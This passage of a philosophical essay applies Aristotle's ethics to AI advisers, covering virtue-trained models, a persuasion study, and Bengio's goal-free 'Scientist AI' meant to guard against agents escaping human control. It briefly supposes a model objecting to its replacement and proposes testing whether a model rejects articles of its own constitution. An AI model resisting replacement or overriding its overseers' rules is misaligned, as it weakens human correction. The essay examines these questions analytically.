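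They interpret the results using the *persona selection model*, a hypothesis that networks learn to simulate many characters during pretraining and that later training selects one of them. If so, 1,000 examples were enough because the model could already simulate a virtuous character. That makes the training look more like selecting an existing character than like forming one through upbringing.

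Aristotle makes a similar comparison in Book 7. People who have just started learning a subject can string its sentences together without yet knowing it, because the knowledge needs time to grow into them. He says that akratic people, who can state the right principle while acting against it, talk like actors on a stage (1147a18–24). In the behavioural tests, the Virtuous models' actions broadly matched what they endorsed, which counts against describing them this way.

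Playing a part can help form a character. A child learns to be fair partly by acting as a fair person would, before she cares much about fairness. Whether fairness has become part of her character depends on whether she stays fair when someone offers her a different part. The researchers could test a Virtuous model in this way by telling it to play an obedient servant, or by training it further on the Subordinate constitution. In their own experiments, further training moved a Generic model in either direction, which suggests that dispositions like these may be easy to replace.

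The hardest condition to test is that the person decides on the act for its own sake. A model that objects to being replaced might value its work, or it might be playing the part of someone who does. Researchers could borrow Zhou and Ackerman's method and check whether the model does better work on a project it has defended than on one it has not.

Article III also raises a puzzle. If a model judges its instructions only because it was trained to, it seems to be obeying one more instruction. A daughter whose parents tell her to think for herself is in the same position. At first she may do it to please them, but eventually she questions their advice too, and sometimes rejects it for reasons they never gave her. The corresponding test for a model would be whether it ever applied Article III to the constitution itself, and could explain which article it rejected and why.

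## Whether an AI could advise without deciding

An AI with no ends of its own could still help someone who has them. In Book 3 of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle mentions that people call in advisers on important questions (1112b10–11), but he does not say that the advisers must share the person's wish.

In Book 6, chapter 10, Aristotle describes an ability that would suit an adviser. Understanding (*synesis*) concerns the same matters as practical wisdom, those that people might puzzle and deliberate over. But practical wisdom commands, because its end is what a person should or shouldn't do, while understanding only judges (1143a8–10). People use understanding when they judge well what someone else says about a practical matter. For example, a woman may see that her brother's plan to sell his house depends on a buyer he hasn't found, without wanting him to sell.

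Aristotle says that understanding is neither having practical wisdom nor acquiring it, which suggests that someone could have one without the other. But he soon adds that we credit the same people with both (1143a25–29). He was thinking of human beings, whose bad desires can distort their judgment, and had no reason to ask whether something with no desires could judge well.

### The case for an adviser without desire

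An adviser needs to contribute only one part of a decision, the reasoning that leads from a wish to a step toward fulfilling it. Suppose a woman wants to walk without pain. An AI system could work out that an operation would probably achieve this, that she needs a referral, and that her doctor can provide one. If this reasoning makes her want to phone the doctor, deliberation has produced her desire. Aristotle's definition doesn't require her to do all the deliberating herself.

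Aristotle also says that people stop inquiring how to act once they have traced the origin of the action back to themselves, and to the ruling part of themselves, because that part decides (1113a5–7). He compares the ruling part to Homer's kings, who announced to the people what they had decided. A king could listen to counsellors first and still be the one who decided.

An adviser's own desires can even bias the advice. A surgeon who earns more by operating has a financial reason to recommend surgery, which an adviser with nothing to gain does not have.

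The woman does have to grasp what the operation is for. In the *Eudemian Ethics*, Aristotle says that the deliberative part of the soul considers a cause, and that the end is one kind of cause (1226b25–26). If she reads "have the operation" and agrees without asking why, she has still decided something, namely to follow the system's advice in order to get better. People sensibly make decisions like this with doctors they trust, and whether it is sensible with an AI depends on whether the AI's advice is trustworthy.

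### A patient choosing between treatments

Suppose the woman is sixty-eight and has a worn knee. She can have it replaced, or do exercises and take painkillers. She hopes to dance at her daughter's wedding in two months. An AI system could list the effects of each treatment, recommend one, or book one.

If the system lists outcomes, it might give the patient an 80% chance of walking without pain a year after the operation and a 50% chance with exercise (these numbers are invented). The list serves her own end, because she asked about her knee in order to walk. But any list of outcomes also depends on what somebody thinks matters. Each treatment has countless effects, including some on the hospital's budget, and the system lists pain, risk and recovery time because patients usually care about those. If she hasn't mentioned the wedding, the weeks on crutches may appear last or not at all.

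To recommend a treatment, the system has to weigh the patient's ends against each other. Suppose that walking without pain is worth 10 points to her, that dancing at the wedding is worth *w* points, and that she can dance only if she puts off the operation.

- The operation scores 0.8 × 10 = 8.
- Exercise scores 0.5 × 10 + *w* = 5 + *w*.

Exercise is therefore the better choice if *w* is more than 3. Medical knowledge can't determine *w*. If she has told the system how much the wedding matters, its recommendation can follow her own ranking. Otherwise the ranking has to come from a source such as a guideline's assumptions about typical patients, the developers' choices, or a tendency the model learned in training. Slama and colleagues found that models recommended donating to the recipients they themselves ranked highly, so a model may well use its own ranking when it doesn't have hers. She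 may also not know how much the wedding matters to her until she thinks about it, and a confident recommendation could stop her from doing so.

If the system books the operation because she has decided on it and asked for an appointment, it carries out her decision. For Aristotle, a decision can include what a friend does for us (1112b27–28), and a booking program could take the friend's place. But if it books the operation because its own ranking puts surgery first, she has decided nothing, and the end comes from whoever or whatever supplied the ranking. In an intermediate case, she finds the appointment in her calendar and leaves it there. She turns up voluntarily, but she may never have deliberated about it.

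So a system that does more doesn't necessarily leave her with less to decide. When it makes a booking she asked for, the decision is more fully hers than when it recommends something based on somebody else's ranking.

### Virtue and goodwill in an adviser

Aristotle traces bad advice to three failings in Book 2 of the *Rhetoric* (1378a6–19). Some advisers lack good sense and form false opinions. Others form true opinions but don't say what they think because of their bad character. Still others have good sense and good character but lack goodwill toward the listener, so they may not recommend what they know to be best.

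"Good sense" here translates *phronesis*, the word for practical wisdom in the *Ethics*. But in this passage Aristotle treats a lack of it simply as forming false opinions, so a well-informed system might have enough of it to advise. Virtue and goodwill are harder for a system to have because both involve desire.

A system without desires would have no motive to lie, so it could not give bad advice in the way the greedy surgeon might. But it could still advise badly through lack of goodwill, like a doctor who knows that the woman would do better to wait until after the wedding but can't be bothered to say so. A friend would ask whether she had anything planned for the summer, while a system without goodwill will ask only if something in its design or training leads it to. Developers who care about patients can try to make it ask, but then the goodwill is theirs. Developers' wish to sell a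 product can shape the advice in the same way.

Xu (2024), in *How Virtuous Can Artificial Intelligence Become*, argues that virtuous advice requires a virtuous adviser. Xu follows Aquinas, for whom virtue belongs to a mind with a will and has God as its ultimate end. Since AI has neither such a mind nor such an end, Xu allows it only "delegated virtues", meaning purposes that designers build in for particular situations. According to Xu, we can delegate by relying on someone who shares our values or by giving instructions detailed enough to cover every situation that might arise, and delegation to AI is of the second kind.

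The theological part of this argument will persuade only readers who share Xu's theology. The claim that good advice needs a good adviser is too strong for a single piece of advice, since the greedy surgeon may be right that this patient needs an operation, and even a leaflet, which has no character, can contain sound advice. The claim is more plausible for advice across many unforeseen situations. A leaflet can't be used to ask whether a patient has a wedding to attend, and a greedy surgeon will sooner or later meet a patient who shouldn't have surgery and is likely to recommend it anyway.

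Language models don't fit neatly into either kind of delegation, because nobody wrote instructions for this patient and we can't assume that the model shares her values. Xu's distinction shows that, before trusting a model's recommendation, someone would have to establish that its training leads it to weigh things as the patient would in cases its developers never considered.

In *Against Moral Deference* (2026), Yang gives a different reason for leaving the final decision to people. Yang thinks that sufficiently advanced AI could deliberate about means, and even about practical ends, but would lack the moral perception needed to notice what matters in a particular case. It therefore couldn't bear responsibility, and people who tried to hand over their moral authority to it would fail. Yang adds that people can develop practical wisdom by examining cases where they and the AI disagree.

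### Giving advice is also an act

Someone could object that advising can't be clearly separated from acting, because giving advice is itself an action. Even a bare list of outcomes has an order and a wording. "Eight in ten patients walk without pain" and "two in ten patients still have pain" may report the same result, but the second could make the woman more hesitant.

This resembles an argument about *nudges*, which change what people do without changing their options. An employer nudges its staff when it enrols them in a pension plan and lets them opt out. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that nudges are inevitable because every choice has to be presented in some way. Koralus (2025), in *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents*, replies that researchers have to work hard to find wordings that reliably change people's choices, and that for many choices a large range of equivalent wordings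 produces roughly the same results. Some of these effects also shrink as people gain experience. One group of researchers argued that no evidence that nudges work remains after correcting for journals' preference for positive results.

Koralus also distinguishes arrangements that someone designed to influence a choice from those that influence it by chance. A steep hill may discourage a walker even if nobody put it there for that purpose. A system without desires could still give advice that someone else had designed to influence the patient. A clinic might instruct it to mention the benefits of surgery first. The system would then be an instrument of the clinic's desire to sell operations, even if it only listed true facts.

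### Advice that changes what people want

The case for an AI adviser assumes that the person supplies the wish, but a conversation can change what they wish for. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared how far AI systems and skilled human persuaders could change people's opinions, using four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations.

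In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, had a text conversation with a persuader, and rated it again. The conversations typically lasted 14 minutes, and the researchers did not tell participants whether the persuader was a human or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics. The human persuaders ranged from ordinary online workers to elite debaters, including four world champions, who chose the topics and received about eight hours of paid preparation.

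| Human persuaders | Their effect, in points above control | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The researchers then let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. This narrowed the AI's lead to 4.1 points. The lead disappeared only when the researchers made the AI write short messages at human speed, which also cut its checkable factual claims from about 37 to about 12 per conversation.

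Across the groups, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants were also poor at spotting falsehoods. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate was almost unrelated to their sense that the persuader had lied.

Agreeing with a policy is closer to asserting than to pursuing, but the fourth experiment measured an action. After talking to an AI or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children, participants could give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. On average, those who talked to the AI gave about 21 pence more than the control group, and those who talked to a canvasser gave about 7 pence more.

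Most of these effects didn't last. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the first three experiments, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. About four and a half months after the fourth experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating. The conversations seem to have led many people to give once without creating a lasting wish to support the charity.

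The researchers had instructed the AI to persuade, so the results don't show that an AI asked for neutral advice would have the same effect. But they make it harder to assume that information is harmless. In the opinion experiments, the AI was instructed to provide information, and a patient reading a long list of facts about two treatments might not be able to tell whether somebody had chosen them to influence her. Even a short-lived effect could matter in her case, because she can't undo a knee replacement after the effect wears off.

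### Scientist AI

Some researchers want to build an AI that has no stake in what people do with its answers. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) propose Scientist AI, a system that would explain and predict events without pursuing goals. Their main concern is that very capable AI agents could escape human control, but the design also bears on whether a machine could advise without desire.

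Scientist AI has two parts. A *world model* generates theories that could explain the data, and gives more weight to those that are simple and fit the data well. An *inference machine* then uses the weighted theories to estimate the probability of an answer to a question, such as whether the woman will walk without pain a year after the operation.

1. The world model proposes two theories. On one, all her pain comes from the knee. On the other, some of it comes from her back.
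2. It gives the knee theory a weight of 70% and the back theory a weight of 30%.
3. The knee theory predicts a 90% chance that she will walk without pain, and the back theory predicts 50%.
4. The weighted average is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.78, so the answer is 78%.

In practice there would be far too many theories to list, so a neural network would approximate the average. The system also wouldn't assume that what people write is true. If a clinic claims on its website that its operations never fail, the system would record that the clinic made this claim and separately estimate whether it is true.

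Bengio and colleagues argue that dangerous agency requires intelligence, ways to affect the world, and goals. They say that something has a goal if it prefers one outcome to another, all else being equal. A chess program has a goal because it prefers winning to losing. A program that sorts images has no goal if it only fits its data, but has a preference if its designers make it count one kind of image twice as heavily as another. They describe having a goal as being able to choose arbitrarily between the goal and its opposite, and infer that an agent needs a lasting internal state to keep track of its choice.

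The design is supposed to prevent such a choice. Each properly posed question has one correct probability, given the data and the starting assumptions, so the system can't pick the answer with the best consequences. It also keeps no memory from one question to the next.

This test for having a goal is easier to pass than Aristotle's requirements for desire. The lopsided image sorter passes it but doesn't pursue anything or take anything as good. So if Scientist AI has no preference between outcomes, it has no desire in Aristotle's sense either. It would come close to what he calls thought that "itself moves nothing".

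But Aristotle would not accept that goals are arbitrary. A doctor wishes for her patient's health because it appears good to her, and wishing for illness instead would be a mistake. If the patient gives little weight to being able to walk for the next ten years, a wise friend might therefore tell her that she is wrong to. Scientist AI could estimate how likely she is to regret her choice, but that would not be a judgment about what is worth wanting.

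### Predictions that make themselves true

Suppose the woman asks whether she will keep up her exercises. If the system answers that she probably will, this may encourage her enough that she does. If it answers that she probably won't, she may give up. Either prediction could turn out to be correct, so accuracy alone doesn't determine which one to give her.

Bengio and colleagues recognize this problem and suggest asking about an imaginary world in which the system's answer has no effect. The patient would then learn how likely she would be to keep exercising if she never saw the answer. That avoids the loop but doesn't quite tell her what she wanted to know, because she will have seen the answer.

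Sometimes several predictions would each come true if released. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), Bengio, Richardson and colleagues have ordinary program code outside the predictor choose between them, using explicit rules that people can inspect. The rule might be to release the most encouraging one. Somebody still has to prefer encouragement, but that preference is written down where others can question it.

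The same paper specifies that, for the predictor to have no stake in outcomes, its training must never reward it for what happens after people receive its answers. The paper calls such a predictor *disinterested*, and "honest" in the limited sense that its answers depend on the data and starting assumptions, not on the effects they would have.

It also sets an upper limit on the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor, meaning one that would make serious harm too likely even with safety checks in place:

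chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ *C* × *R*

*R* is the largest share of dangerous predictors found, before training, among predictors that fit the training objective about equally well. *C* is the most that training could multiply this share. If *R* were one in a billion and *C* were 1,000, the chance would be at most one in a million.

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues prove this inequality under stated assumptions, but they only argue that *C* and *R* are small and do not measure them. They reason that causing serious harm would take many coordinated errors, which few predictors would make by chance, and that training does not directly favour such predictors. The result does not cover mistakes due to missing data, misuse by people, or AI agents built on top of the predictor. They say what the step that separates facts from claims must achieve, but give no finished algorithm for it.

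They would record a sentence such as "torture is wrong" as something a particular person said, and they don't guarantee that the predictor would converge on moral truth, if there is any. The patient would therefore still have to weigh the wedding against the knee.

It would also be hard to check that a trained predictor had no goals. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) finds technical and conceptual problems with looking for goals in either a system's behaviour or its internal states.

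### From predictor to agent

Even a predictor without goals can become part of a system that acts. Bengio and colleagues point out that a user could repeatedly ask the predictor what an agent would do to achieve some goal, and have another program carry out the answers. The combined system might then book operations all day, but the goal would be the user's, as it was with the General Problem Solver.

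They also propose using Scientist AI to check other systems. If an agent proposed to book the woman's operation, the predictor would estimate the probability of harm, and the booking would go ahead only if that probability was below a set limit. People would have to choose the limit and define harm. A hospital might count infections but overlook the effect on a patient's plans, such as a wedding. *AI Safety* (2026) places such a predictor within a larger arrangement that includes independent verification and controls on what the whole system may do.

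There may be little demand for an AI that only answers questions. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) accepts that highly capable systems need not be agents, but expects economic pressure to favour autonomous ones because they need less human oversight. A busy hospital would save more staff time with a system that books appointments than with one that explains them.

### Asking the person questions

Aristotle quotes Hesiod, who ranks the person who works everything out for himself above the person who listens to good advice, and both above the person who does neither (1095b10–13). Koralus fears that AI could leave people with a version of this problem. They may be unable to cope with the number and difficulty of their choices without its help, but if they use it, they may stop governing themselves and live by what he calls "autocomplete for life". He proposes that AI should, like Socrates, ask questions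 that help people reach their own judgments.

Xu describes a similar proposal by Francisco Lara and Jan Deckers, who reject machines that make moral decisions for people. They also object to machines that give advice based on a person's stated values, because the person may not see how the advice follows from those values and may stop reflecting on them. Their "Socratic" assistant lets the person propose a solution first, then asks about the facts, concepts and logic behind it. It might also ask whether the person is too tired to make an important decision.

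Questions can steer people too. Xu notes that when the assistant asks whether someone realizes an argument isn't valid, or a value isn't common, it has already made a judgment for them. Choosing to ask the woman "Have you thought about how you would feel if you missed the dancing?" could also push her toward exercise as effectively as a recommendation would.

Still, a question gives her a chance to say what she wants, which a recommendation doesn't. The system could ask which of her plans for the next year she would least like to give up, without mentioning the wedding, and then ask what she would accept in return for walking without pain. She might answer that she would rather walk to the shops for ten years than dance for one evening. The system could use her answer to fill in *w* and recommend the operation.
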